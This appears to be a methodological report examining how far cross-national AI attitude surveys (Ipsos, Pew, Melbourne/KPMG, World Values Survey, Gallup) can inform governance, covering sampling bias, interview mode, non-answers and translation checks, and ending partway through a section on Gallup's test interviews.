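# How far cross-national surveys of attitudes to AI can be trusted to inform governance

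## What the international AI surveys measure and how their results are used

In cross-national surveys of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI), researchers ask people in many countries the same questions to compare their answers. The market-research company Ipsos has run one such survey, the AI Monitor, every year since 2022. In the June 2026 edition, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services using AI make them excited, compared with 33% in the United States. The first key finding in Ipsos' summary of the results, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), is that whether people are positive or sceptical about AI depends on where they live.

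Part of the 50-point gap between China (83 percent) and the United States (33 percent) may come from who answered, how they understood "excited" in their own language, how readily they agree with any statement, and how free they felt to disagree with this one. A policymaker who takes the whole gap as a difference in what people think of AI might conclude that a Chinese ministry can put AI into schools and clinics without much resistance, while an American agency has to win people over first, perhaps with rules on safety and disclosure. A forecaster who makes the same assumption might expect faster adoption in China and stricter regulation in the United States.

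### Five surveys and their questions

Besides the AI Monitor, four large surveys include questions on AI. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, polled 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) reported in *How People Around the World View AI* that in the median country 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 16% were more excited than concerned. The University of Melbourne ran a study of 47 countries, funded by the consulting firm KPMG. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones.

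The World Values Survey is an academic project in which national teams ask about beliefs and values every few years. Its eighth wave began in January 2024 and runs to 2026, according to the Institute for Social Research's *WVS World Values Survey*, and includes a question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, analysed the provisional data. Of 40,960 respondents, 19,389 gave a favourable answer, 14,414 gave an unfavourable one, and 4,730 had not heard of AI. Gallup added AI questions to its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* gives the lack of standardised global data as the reason for adding them, and describes test interviews in four countries that led to changes in the questions before the survey began.

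The table sets out the five. Interview mode means how the questions reach people: online, by telephone or face to face.

| Survey | Sponsor | Countries and sample | Interview mode | Fieldwork | Key question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos AI Monitor 2026 | Ipsos | 32 countries (the 2025 wave had 23,216 adults in 30) | Mostly online | 2026 | Agree or disagree: products and services using AI make me excited |
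| Pew Global Attitudes Survey | Pew Research Center | 25 countries; 28,333 adults outside the US, 5,023 in the US | Telephone in 13, face to face in 10, standing panels in Australia and the US | January to June 2025 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both? |
| Melbourne/KPMG | University of Melbourne and KPMG | 47 countries; 48,340 people | Online | November 2024 to January 2025 | How willing are you to trust AI systems? |
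| World Values Survey, Wave 8 | World Values Survey Association | 24 country samples so far; 40,960 people | Varies by country | 2024 to 2026 | Is AI good or bad for humanity? |
| Gallup World Poll 2026 | Gallup, with Microsoft | More than 140 countries; about 1,000 adults in most | Mainly telephone or face to face | 2026 | Separate yes/no questions on feelings about AI, such as happy, sad or worried |

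These surveys ask different questions. Ipsos asks how people feel about products and lets them say they are both excited and nervous, as many do. Pew asks them to weigh the two feelings against each other. The Melbourne question concerns trust, and the World Values Survey asks people to judge on behalf of humanity. Flanders and Nungsari treat accepting AI for personal use, accepting handing decisions to it, and approving of its spread through society as separate judgements. They also decline to call a favourable answer "support", because respondents were not choosing a policy. So even if the gap between the 83 and the 33 were a perfectly measured difference in excitement about products, it would not show policymakers whether Chinese and American people want different rules.

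A latent attitude is survey researchers' term for the opinion a question is meant to capture. Pollsters cannot observe it directly and must infer it from people's answers, and that inference can fail in different ways in different countries.

### How the figures reach governance documents

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) write that public opinion matters both for where AI policy should go and for where it will go. They list three purposes of public opinion research, which are to understand attitudes and behaviour, to monitor AI's effects on society, and to give people a voice in decisions about the technology. Documents that cite the polls use them for all three purposes, often without distinguishing one from another.

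The public-opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of data from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, combines results from Ipsos, Pew, the Melbourne study and others into a short list of highlights. Two of these are that Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly (31%, against an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore) and that nervousness rose most in India, by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. Both come from the 2025 Ipsos survey, so the United States ranked last only among the 30 countries Ipsos polled. Pew asked a similar question about trust in a different set of countries and recorded 44% for the United States and 22% for Greece, which Ipsos had not polled.

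The same chapter reports a survey, conducted by Ipsos (2026) for Google, on what governments should put first. Across 21 countries, 58% of respondents preferred advancing science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, and 41% preferred protecting affected industries through regulation. The wording presents protecting industries as the only purpose of regulation and leaves out safety, privacy and fraud. Gillespie and colleagues asked whether AI regulation is necessary and call the result, 70% saying yes, "a strong public mandate". Readers can therefore quote a multi-country average to claim public support for either innovation or regulation.

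The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) used its own survey to support a policy argument. In *Human Development progress slows to a 35-year low*, its press release of 6 May 2025 for that year's Human Development Report, UNDP reported that two thirds of respondents in less developed countries expected to use AI in education, health or work within a year. It concluded that closing gaps in electricity and internet access had become more urgent. The figure comes from UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), which interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, in 36 languages. Interviews were by telephone in 19 countries and over the web in Germany and the United States. The telephone surveys could not reach people without a phone, who are also among the most likely to lack electricity. The true share may well be lower than two thirds, but the case for expanding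 access to electricity would still hold if it were one half or one third.

The comparison with other countries matters more in an Australian example. Stockhead's *Australians less trusting of AI than most countries* reported that 30% of Australians in the Melbourne study thought the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, the lowest share of any country. On 30 April 2025, days before a federal election, the campaign Australians for AI Safety cited the study in a press release, which the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces. The campaign presented the low trust alongside a scorecard of the parties' positions on an AI safety institute and an AI act. Melbourne Business School, where the study's leaders work, took the results to mean that Australians need stronger safeguards, clearer guidance and better understanding "before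 they fully embrace it". The campaign treated low trust as a reason to restrain AI companies, while the business school also saw it as an obstacle to adoption that good rules could remove.

### What a reported gap consists of

The percentage that a pollster reports for a country is the sum of three things:

observed percentage = true percentage + bias + sampling error

The true percentage is what the pollster would find if every adult in the country answered and everyone used the same standard to turn their attitude into an answer. Sampling error is the random difference from that percentage that arises because the pollster asks only some adults. Another sample drawn the same way would have a different error, and over many samples the errors would average out to zero. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging because it comes from the procedure, such as a sample that leaves out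 villages, a translation that sounds more positive than the original, or respondents' habit of agreeing with interviewers.

Subtracting country B's equation from country A's gives the gap:

**observed gap = true gap + (bias in country A − bias in country B) + sampling error**

The term in brackets is the differential bias, an error that differs in size or direction between countries and so distorts the comparison as well as the levels. Suppose that politeness raises reported excitement by 10 points in both China and the United States. The true figures would be 73% and 23%, so both reported levels would be wrong but the 50-point gap between them would be correct. If the bias were instead 20 points in China and 5 in the United States, the true figures would be 63% and 28%, and 15 of the 50 points would come from bias.

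Bias cancels out of a comparison between two countries only if it shifts both results by the same number of points. People in both countries can misreport at the same rate and still distort the gap. If half of the people who are not excited about AI in each country say that they are, a survey will record true shares of 60% and 20% as 80% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 20 because the country with fewer enthusiasts has more people who could misreport. Differential bias can therefore hide a real difference as well as create a false one, and readers who always shrink reported gaps will sometimes correct in the wrong direction.

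A larger sample helps with only one of the three terms. For a simple random sample of n people in each country, the standard error of a gap between two shares p and q, which is the typical size of its sampling error, is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ]

With shares of 83% and 33% and 1,000 people surveyed in each country, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points, so the usual 95% margin is just under 4 points either way. With 100,000 people in each, the margin falls below half a point. A larger sample doesn't reduce differential bias, however. If that bias is 15 points, the typical total error, the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error, only falls from 15.1 to 15.0 points. The hundredfold increase in interviews leaves the estimate almost as far from the true difference, but the narrower margin printed beside it will make it look more trustworthy.

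No one can calculate the differential bias from the two percentages alone, because the observed gap is the sum of the true gap and the differential bias. A true gap of 50 points with no bias produces the same data as a true gap of 20 points with 30 points of bias. Separating them requires other information, such as an experiment inside the survey, a second question, or a record of what people did.

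### Levels, rankings, trends and relationships

How much harm bias does depends on how the data are used. Bias that two countries share cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other, but a single country's level, such as the 70% who call regulation necessary, includes all of the survey's bias. A level is still usable when the conclusion needs only a rough magnitude, as UNDP's does.

The order of two countries in a ranking is correct as long as any differential bias is smaller than the gap between them. In the AI Index trust figures, the United States ranks last at 31%, but Japan is at 32% and Hungary at 33%. With 1,000 respondents in each country, the 95% margin on such a gap is about 4 points from sampling error alone. The evidence therefore supports calling the United States "among the lowest of the 30" but not "lowest in the world". The 50-point gap between the United States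 and Singapore is far larger than sampling error, and the only open question is how much of it is differential bias.

A trend within one country swaps the second country for an earlier year:

observed change = true change + (bias now − bias then) + sampling error

If the pollster keeps the sampling method, wording and interview mode the same, most of the bias should be the same in both years and cancel out when the years are compared. India's 14-point rise in nervousness is therefore better evidence that attitudes in India changed than its position in the table is that they differ from those elsewhere. The rise is not proof, because the people a pollster can reach may change as internet access spreads. Trends in a global average are weaker evidence still, because the average can move when a country joins or leaves the survey. The AI Index reports that the share of people who see more benefits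 than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59% in a year, but notes that Ipsos's set of countries has changed over time.

The last use is to study which kinds of people within a country are favourable to AI, and whether the same kinds are favourable elsewhere. A constant national bias does not distort these comparisons. If every respondent in a country overstates a view by the same amount, subtracting the country's average from each answer removes the overstatement and keeps the differences between people. Flanders and Nungsari do this for the values they use as predictors, and their model also gives each country its own baseline for the AI question. Their main result is that optimism about science and technology is the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI in the pooled data and is among the leading predictors in all 24 samples.

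Bias that varies from person to person can still mislead. If enough respondents pick the positive option on every question, their answers alone will produce a correlation between enthusiasm for science and enthusiasm for AI. Some relationships also differ between groups. Flanders and Nungsari grouped respondents by their broader values and found that distance from religious authority was associated with a favourable view of AI in one group and, less certainly, with an unfavourable view in another.

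National bias in each average can distort relationships between country averages. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per head and the share of its adults who have heard a lot about AI. The link is plausible, but outside Australia and the United States, Pew interviewed by telephone only in high-income countries and face to face in poorer ones and Israel, so any effect of interview mode on the answers would also vary with income.

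## Who is asked, by what method, and what happens to people with no opinion

Ipsos and Pew both measure excitement about AI, but their results rank some countries in opposite orders. Poushter and colleagues report that in Pew's survey in early 2025, 14% of Indonesians and 22% of Swedes were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. In Ipsos's survey of March and April 2026, 76% of Indonesians and 36% of Swedes agreed that AI products and services excite them.

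Different questions and dates account for some of this, but the two pollsters also recruited respondents differently and used different methods to ask the questions. Pollsters and analysts also have several incompatible ways of counting people who have never heard of AI or don't know what they think of it. Each of these choices can move one country's percentage more than another's, and so create differential bias.

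### How far the two rankings disagree

Twenty-two countries appear in both surveys. A common way to compare two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. Each country gets a rank in each survey, tied countries share the average of their ranks, and d is the difference between a country's two ranks. With n countries and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

The rank correlation between the two surveys is 1 if both put the countries in the same order, −1 if one order reverses the other, and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. A rough calculation for the 22 countries, comparing Pew's share "more excited than concerned" with Ipsos's share "excited", gives about 0.3. A correlation of that size means that the surveys will agree on which of two randomly chosen countries is more excited roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With so few countries the estimate is imprecise, and the usual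 approximation gives a 95% range of about −0.1 to 0.6.

Sampling error can't be the main reason the correlation is so low. Pew interviewed roughly 1,200 people in a typical country, so a share of 15% has a standard error of about 1 point, or perhaps 1.5 allowing for complicated sample designs. Because the share of people who are mainly excited has a standard deviation of 4.6 points across Pew's 25 countries, sampling error would lower a perfect correlation only to a little over 0.9. Ipsos interviewed fewer people per country, about 735 on average (23,532 across 32 countries), but its national figures vary much more than Pew's, so sampling error matters even less there.

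A year's change in opinion is also unlikely to explain the difference between the two surveys by itself. The gap between Indonesia and Sweden would have had to swing by 48 points between early 2025 and spring 2026. India's 14-point rise in nervousness, the largest that Ipsos recorded between 2024 and 2025, is less than a third of that.

Worry is harder to compare across the two surveys. Across Pew's 25 countries, the rank correlation between the share mainly excited and the share mainly concerned is about −0.8, partly because respondents can pick only one answer. Ipsos's respondents can be both excited and nervous, so the closest Pew equivalent to Ipsos's nervous group is everyone who is at least as concerned as excited. Counting that way changes the order of the countries. South Korea has the smallest share of mainly concerned adults in Pew's survey, 16%, while Spain has 39%. When people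 who are equally concerned and excited are included, both countries reach 77%. Indonesia and Sweden go from 32% and 31% to 81% and 76%. Pew's "more concerned" column is therefore a poor check on Ipsos's nervousness figures, and anyone who ranks countries by worry first has to decide how to count people with mixed feelings.

### Who gets into the sample

Pew tries to give every adult in a country some chance of selection. For its American panel, the best documented case, Pew mails invitations to a random sample of addresses from a Postal Service list that covers between 90% and 98% of the population, according to Poushter and colleagues. About 11% respond to the recruitment survey, and 73% of those whom Pew then invites agree to join the panel. Of those who joined, 34% were still active in June 2025, and 88% of the active members whom Pew contacted that month completed the survey. Pew puts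 the overall response rate at 3%.

So even a careful survey loses 97 of every 100 people it sets out to reach. Pew still controls who is invited, and nobody can volunteer for the panel. It can also weight the respondents to match the country on traits that might be related to their views. For the June survey, these included age, education, religion, party, volunteering, how people voted in 2024 and how often they use the internet. People who don't go online can answer by telephone, as 181 of the 5,023 respondents did.

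An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for small rewards. Its operator can match it to the census by age, sex and region, but cannot know what chance any given adult had of being in it. Most of the AI Monitor's respondents come from online panels that do not recruit by randomly drawing addresses. Ipsos also runs randomly recruited panels, including KnowledgePanel, which draws its members by address as Pew does. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI, used KnowledgePanel to poll 2,015 American adults in October 2026. The questionnaire included a fictitious AI service among the choices, and Ipsos removes anyone who picks it before handing over the data.

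Self-selection matters for AI questions in particular, because the people who are easiest to find online tend to like AI more. Poushter and colleagues found that in many countries people who are online almost constantly are less worried than everyone else. In Greece, 20% of these constant users were mainly concerned, against 52% of those online less often. Constant users make up 14% of Greek adults (Pew Research Center, 2025), so the combined figure is 0.14 × 20 + 0.86 × 52, or about 47%, which matches Pew's national figure. If an opt-in panel in Greece had the right mix of ages and sexes but half its members were constant users, the same calculation would give 36%, understating worry by 11 points. Weighting on age and sex would correct only the part of the error due to age and sex.

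This error differs from country to country, because constant users are 14% of adults in Greece and 56% in Japan. Ipsos warns in its methodology note that its samples in some countries, including Indonesia, India, Brazil and South Africa, are more urban, better educated and more connected than the population. Sweden is not on that list. Ipsos also excludes everyone aged 75 or over.

### What coverage can explain

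Pew's data are good enough to calculate an upper limit on the coverage problem. If a share w of adults never use the internet and a share p of all adults hold some view, then the share of internet users who hold it is at most p ÷ (1 − w). This maximum occurs when no offline adult holds the view. An online survey that represented internet users properly could not produce a higher figure.

Pew Research Center's *Most adults across 24 countries are online* reports that a median of 9% of adults across those countries do not use the internet. The share is 4% in Sweden, 16% in Mexico, 18% in Indonesia, 24% in South Africa and 36% in India. Pew found that 14% of Indonesian adults were "more excited than concerned". If all of them were online, the share among online adults would be 14 ÷ 0.82, or 17%. Leaving out offline Indonesians could therefore raise Pew's figure by at most 3 points, while Ipsos's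 figure is 62 points higher.

A panel of urban graduates is narrower than the online population, so a tougher test is to assume that the panel represented only the 35% of Indonesians who are online almost constantly, and that this group included all of the 14% of Indonesians who are mainly excited. Even then, only 40% of the group (14 ÷ 0.35) would be mainly excited, far short of 76%. Coverage alone therefore cannot produce the Indonesian result.

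Differences in coverage and in the question together come much closer to explaining the gap between the two surveys. Someone who is equally excited and concerned could well agree with Ipsos's statement, so the table combines Pew's mainly excited and "equally concerned and excited" groups and applies the same ceiling.

| | Indonesia | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025: more excited than concerned | 14% | 22% |
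| Highest possible share among internet users | 17% | 23% |
| Pew 2025: more excited, or equally excited and concerned | 63% | 67% |
| Highest possible share among internet users | 77% | 70% |
| Ipsos 2026: AI products and services make me excited | 76% | 36% |

The Indonesian figures can now barely be reconciled, and only on the extreme assumption that no offline Indonesian feels any excitement about AI. If some do, either some of the Indonesians who would have told Pew they were mainly concerned must also have agreed with Ipsos's statement, or opinion must have become more favourable between the two surveys.

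Sweden is the hardest case to explain. Hardly anyone there is offline, so coverage can explain almost nothing, and the two other known features of Ipsos's sample should make it keener on AI than the country as a whole. The sample leaves out people over 75, which should make it slightly keener, because 36% of Swedes aged 50 and over were mainly concerned in Pew's data, against 24% of those under 35. It also leans towards heavy internet users, who should be keener too. Yet the share of Swedes who agreed with Ipsos's statement is 31 points below the 67% who told Pew that they were at least as excited as concerned. If every mainly excited Swede agreed with the statement, then less than a third of Swedes with evenly mixed feelings did. In Indonesia, nearly everyone with evenly mixed feelings must have agreed.

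So people who gave Pew the same answer seem to have answered Ipsos very differently depending on where they live. Better sampling would not remove that difference. It could come from what "excited" means in Swedish and Indonesian, from how readily people in each country agree with a statement, or from the presence of an interviewer. A policymaker can reasonably conclude that the Ipsos figure for Indonesia describes Indonesians who are online and is somewhat too high for the whole country, but the claim that Indonesians are 40 points more excited than Swedes needs a different kind of evidence.

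### Telephone, doorstep and screen

Interview mode affects both who takes part and how they answer. Pew's home visits in ten countries reach people whom an online survey would miss. Pew interviewed Indonesians face to face and Swedes by phone, while most people in Ipsos's survey filled in a questionnaire alone. People may give answers that make them look better when they are talking to an interviewer, an effect known as social desirability bias. Mode also affects the share of people who give no answer.

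In the countries Pew surveyed by telephone, an average of 2% of people gave none of the three answers to its question about excitement and concern, and no country exceeded 6%. In Australia and the United States, where most respondents answered online, the figure was 1% or less. In the countries surveyed face to face, it averaged 12% and ranged from 5% in Indonesia and Brazil to 26% in India.

Most of the face-to-face countries are poorer and have heard less about AI, which explains only part of why more people there have no view. In Israel, a rich country where Pew interviewed face to face, 18% had heard nothing about AI and 16% gave no answer about their feelings. In Greece, where Pew interviewed by telephone, 17% had heard nothing but only 3% gave no answer. In South Korea, also by telephone, the figures were 21% and 1%. Three countries are too few to show that the interview mode causes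 the gap, which may reflect the habits of the local fieldwork teams just as much. Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre each directed some of the interviewing for Pew, and interviewers who accept a shrug will record more non-answers than those who repeat the question until they get an answer.

If some interviewers press people with no opinion for an answer, those people are likely to choose "equally concerned and excited". The data are somewhat consistent with this. In the four countries with the most non-answers (India, Nigeria, Turkey and Israel), an average of 36% chose this middle option, compared with an average of 45% in the other 21. Some of the 61% who chose it in South Korea may be people with no opinion whom a Turkish interviewer would have recorded as "don't know". This is a guess from national averages, which would look the same if those people were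 really ambivalent.

The answer options matter as well. Pew offered "not sure" as an option when it asked about trust in various governments to regulate AI, but not when it asked about excitement and concern. In Japan, 1% gave no answer on excitement and concern, while 27% were not sure whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI and 37% were not sure about the European Union. Some of the difference is real because the trust questions are harder, but a survey that doesn't offer "not sure" will also record few people as unsure.

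### Dropping the people who don't answer

Analysts often calculate percentages only among people who gave a substantive answer. If a share a of all adults gave a particular answer and a share u gave no substantive answer, the published figure is a ÷ (1 − u). This barely changes the figures when u is 1%, but it raises every figure for the country by a third when u is 25%.

In Pew's data, the effect of excluding people who gave no answer is clearest in India. Of all Indian adults, 16% were more excited than concerned, 19% were more concerned than excited, and 39% were equally both. The remaining 26% gave none of these answers. Excluding them raises the three shares to 22%, 26% and 53%. In the United States, where 1% gave no answer, the share who were more excited stays at 10%. The exclusion therefore widens India's lead over the United States on this measure from 6 points to nearly 12.

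| Country | Gave none of the three answers | Mainly excited, all adults | Mainly excited, among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Turkey | 20% | 19% | 24% |
| Israel | 16% | 29% | 35% |
| Sweden | 2% | 22% | 22% |
| United States | 1% | 10% | 10% |

Dropping non-answers also changes the rankings. India moves from a tie for eleventh place among the 25 countries to sixth, and Sweden slips from a tie for second to fourth. A country's percentages rise more when more of its respondents gave no answer. The share of Indians with at least as much concern as excitement rises from 58% to 78%, so dropping non-answers can make India look both much more excited and much more worried.

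Dropping people who give no answer amounts to assuming that they would have split the same way as everybody else. Pew's results give reasons to doubt this. In ten of the countries, including Israel, people aged 50 and over were less likely to answer than those under 35, and in several countries people with less education were less likely to answer. Both groups tend to be more concerned when they do answer. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were mainly excited, against 15% of those aged 50 and over. If the Israelis who gave no answer resembled the older group, the national share who were mainly excited would be about 31%, lower than the 35% that comes from dropping them.

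A more cautious approach is to report how far the result could move depending on the views of people who gave no opinion. The share of Indians who are mainly excited would be 16% if none of these people were, and 42% if all of them were. Neither extreme is plausible, but across that range India could rank anywhere from the middle of Pew's list to the very top. The published 95% margin of error, a few points either way, does not include this uncertainty.

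### Answers from people who have not heard of AI

Including everyone also has a drawback, because many people who answer know little about AI. Before asking how people felt about AI, Pew described it in one sentence, which mentioned recognising speech and pictures, and asked how much they had heard about it. In India, 35% had heard nothing, 19% did not answer, and the remaining 46% had heard at least a little. Yet 74% told Pew how AI in daily life made them feel, so at least 28% of Indian adults must have described their feelings about something they had not said they had heard of. In Indonesia, 43% had heard nothing and only 5% declined to state a feeling, so at least 38% of all adults stated a feeling about AI after saying they had heard nothing about it.

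The same thing happens on a larger scale with the trust question, which governments are more likely to quote. In Pew's survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of any country. Only 46% had heard even a little about AI, so at least 43% of all Indian adults expressed that trust without having said that they knew of the technology. They probably meant that they trust India, or its government, to deal with whatever comes up. That attitude is real and useful to know about, but it is little help in judging what they think about AI policy. In Greece, where trust was lowest at 22%, 82% of adults had heard at least a little about AI. The 67-point gap in trust is therefore between a largely uninformed public and a largely informed one.

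Gallup asks about awareness first and skips the attitude questions for people who have not heard of AI. Lau and Nugroho were less sure what to do with people who know about AI but don't use it. In the 48 test interviews, many of these people gave reasoned answers (one Indian non-user explained that AI tools get better with more training data). Gallup decided to keep them in and monitor how well they understand the questions during the 2026 fieldwork. The test interviews covered only four countries, so they are weak evidence for a decision that affects 140 countries.

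Filtering out people who have not heard of AI makes the answers better informed, but it limits the comparison between countries to people who have. If awareness in Gallup's survey is similar to that in Pew's, the Indian results will describe fewer than half of India's adults and the American results about 95% of America's. The Indian respondents will also be less typical of their country, because people in a poor country who have heard of AI are younger, better educated and more often online than those who have not. Multiplying each result by the share of adults who are aware of AI converts it to a share of all adults, which is safer to compare when the question is how many people in a country hold a view.

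### The World Values Survey's "not heard" code

Countries applied such a rule unevenly in the eighth wave of the World Values Survey. Its question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity has separate codes for not having heard of AI, answering "don't know" and giving no answer. Flanders and Nungsari checked the use of these codes in each of the 24 country samples.

| Response | People | Share of the sample |
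|---|---|---|
| AI is good for humanity | 19,389 | 47.3% |
| AI is bad for humanity | 14,414 | 35.2% |
| Has not heard of AI | 4,730 | 11.5% |
| Don't know | 1,963 | 4.8% |
| No answer | 392 | 1.0% |
| Not asked, or unavailable | 72 | 0.2% |

The headline result depends on whether people who didn't take a side are counted. With survey weights, 47% of all respondents think AI is good for humanity, compared with 57% of those who took a side, so a campaigner could truthfully report either a minority or a majority.

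A bigger problem, in the third row, is that Morocco and Singapore recorded nobody who had not heard of AI. That is nearly believable for Singapore but not for Morocco, since Egypt and Indonesia, which Flanders and Nungsari put in the same group as Morocco based on their people's values, have many such people. Flanders and Nungsari suggest that a zero like this may reflect the questionnaire or its translation. If a national team leaves out the option, or interviewers don't offer it, people who have never heard of AI must say "don't know", refuse, or take a side. In seven of the 24 samples, at least 10% of respondents fall into the "don't know" and no-answer codes.

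Flanders and Nungsari then tested how much this matters for one estimate, the share of a country's people who are able to evaluate AI. Their main version compares people who took a side with people coded as not having heard, and leaves out those who said "don't know". The other version counts "don't know" as being unable to evaluate. Switching between the two moved a country's estimate by as much as 32.4 percentage points. For example, if no one in a country is coded as not having heard and a third of people say "don't know", the first version gives 100% and the second 67%. The 32.4-point change is in awareness, not favourability, but the favourable share has the same problem because its denominator includes the same people.

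Counting people who had not heard of AI changes the ranking of Flanders and Nungsari's three groups of countries. Among people who took a side, 65.7% were favourable in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, 61.0% in a group of ten mostly richer countries that includes Canada, Japan, Sweden and the United States, and 57.3% in ten others, such as Kenya, Pakistan and Peru. But the first group also has the most people who had not heard of AI. Including such people in every group's denominator puts the richer group ahead at about 57%, with the first group at 54% and the third at 50%. Flanders and Nungsari caution that the first group's high figure rests on a more selected set of people, especially in Indonesia and Egypt. Morocco's figure of zero for "not heard" also omits an unknown number of people who belong in that row, so the first group's true share is probably lower still.

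A person who has never heard of AI has no attitude to measure, so no recoding can recover one. The analyst has to choose whom the percentage describes, and the choice should depend on how the figure will be used. A government that wants to know whether the public backs a planned use of AI should look at the share of all adults, because people without an opinion have not given their support. A forecaster who wants to know how a country will react once AI has reached everyone will care more about people who already have a view. But those people heard about AI early, and in Pew's data the people who hear about it first are usually the ones who like it most.

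## Question wording and translation

Ipsos found that 76% of Indonesians and 36% of Swedes agreed with a statement whose English version says that AI products and services "make me excited". Neither Swedish nor Indonesian has an exact equivalent of "excited". The apparent nearest match in Swedish, *upphetsad*, suggests agitation or sexual arousal, so a translator will probably use *entusiastisk* (enthusiastic) or rephrase the sentence with *spännande* (thrilling, intriguing). An Indonesian translator might choose *bersemangat* (spirited, full of energy). A mildly curious Swede could agree that AI is *spännande* but disagree that it makes them *entusiastisk*, so the Swedish figure can depend on the translator's choice as well as on attitudes to AI.

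### What shifts between languages

Sometimes one word in the target language covers two answers that the original keeps separate. The German word *aufgeregt* can mean either excited or nervous, so using it to translate "excited" would pick up some of the nervousness that Ipsos measures with a separate statement. German researchers who write their own questions can avoid the word. The German version of the ATTARI-12, an AI attitude scale that *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reproduces, asks people to rate "Ich freue mich auf zukünftige Entwicklungen" (roughly, "I look forward to future developments"). Another item mentions only "strong negative emotions", which is easy to translate but does not distinguish fear from anger.

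The name of the technology has different associations in different languages. English "artificial" can mean fake as well as man-made, while the Chinese term, *rengong zhineng*, means something closer to "human-made intelligence". The name can also change within one language. In 2021 Pew asked Americans about "artificial intelligence computer programs", and it now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, points out that Pew reports the answers as one trend, in which the ratio of mainly concerned to mainly excited Americans rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. Most of that rise is probably real, since such a small change in wording seems unlikely to have so large an effect. But the size of the wording effect is unknown, because Pew did not put both versions to random halves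 of one sample.

The translation of labels on agree/disagree scales can also affect answers. A Chinese translator can turn "somewhat agree" into *bijiao tongyi* (relatively agree) or *youdian tongyi* (agree a bit). The second is weaker, so more people may choose "strongly agree" instead. If only the labels within the "agree" half shift, the total share who agree should stay about the same, which makes it safer to compare across languages than the share who strongly agree.

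### How survey teams check a translation

The standard safeguard is TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation), which the survey methodologist Janet Harkness developed and the European Social Survey uses. Two translators work separately from the same original, then go through their versions line by line with a reviewer who knows survey design. An adjudicator settles any remaining disagreements, and interviewers test the result on a few people from the target population. The team records each decision so that an analyst who later finds an odd result in one country can look up the wording.

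Parallel translation is useful when the translators disagree. If one writes *entusiastisk* and the other *spännande*, the team learns that the English word was ambiguous and can ask the question's designers which feeling they meant. A single translator would have picked one word, probably without noticing the ambiguity.

In back-translation, the older check, a second translator who has not seen the original puts the draft back into English, and the team compares the two English texts. This catches omissions and plain errors but tends to miss shifts of meaning, because a word-for-word translation comes back matching the original. For example, *aufgeregt* returns as "excited" despite the shift in meaning, while a natural German sentence returns as "I look forward to" and looks like a mistake. A team that relies on the comparison will drift towards literal translations, and it never examines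 the text that respondents will read.

Back-translation can catch some translation problems and miss others, as a Chinese scale on attitudes to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, shows. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version*, by AlShakhsi, Yankouskaya and colleagues, prints the English and Chinese items side by side. One set of items concerns language models in general ("I fear them") and the other concerns the model a person uses most ("I fear it"). Both became the same Chinese sentence, *wo weiju ta*, so people can tell which they are rating only from the instruction above the items. Translating the items back into English would give "I fear it" twice, which would reveal the lost plural. But *weiju* is also a formal word, nearer to "dread" than the everyday *haipa* (to be afraid), and back-translation would miss that difference because *weiju* would still come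 back as "fear". AlShakhsi and colleagues tested whether the scale works the same way for light and heavy users among 576 people in China, but that comparison cannot show whether a Chinese score means the same as a British one.

AI models now do some of the work of translating surveys. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, used models to translate its survey and, separately, to back-translate it. One author reviewed every back-translation, and a French speaker read the French version. The researchers still warn that answers in Chinese and Hindi may partly reflect the translation. *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure* (2024) describes a more modest use, flagging features of a question that could cause trouble in another language. On average, the models flagged 0.61 fewer kinds of problem per question for Gallup's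 questions than for a set of deliberately questionable ones, and 0.24 fewer for the World Values Survey's. The models can therefore distinguish weak source questions from better ones to some extent, and catching ambiguity in the English takes less work than repairing it in 30 languages.

### Gallup's test interviews

Even a perfect translation fails if people in different countries think of different things when they hear "AI". To check for this, Gallup had local interviewers conduct cognitive interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in November and December 2025. In a cognitive interview, the interviewer asks how a person understood a draft question and arrived at an answer.

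Lau and Nugroho report that when interviewers asked what AI meant, people mostly described chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and business software. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" for AI in general. Gallup then tried a conceptual definition, that AI lets computers do things that usually require human thinking, but it confused people in all four countries. Gallup replaced it with common uses, such as writing text, creating images and answering questions, and the names of specific AI tools. The German ATTARI-12 and Pew's 2021 question wording both open with a conceptual definition like the one Gallup dropped.

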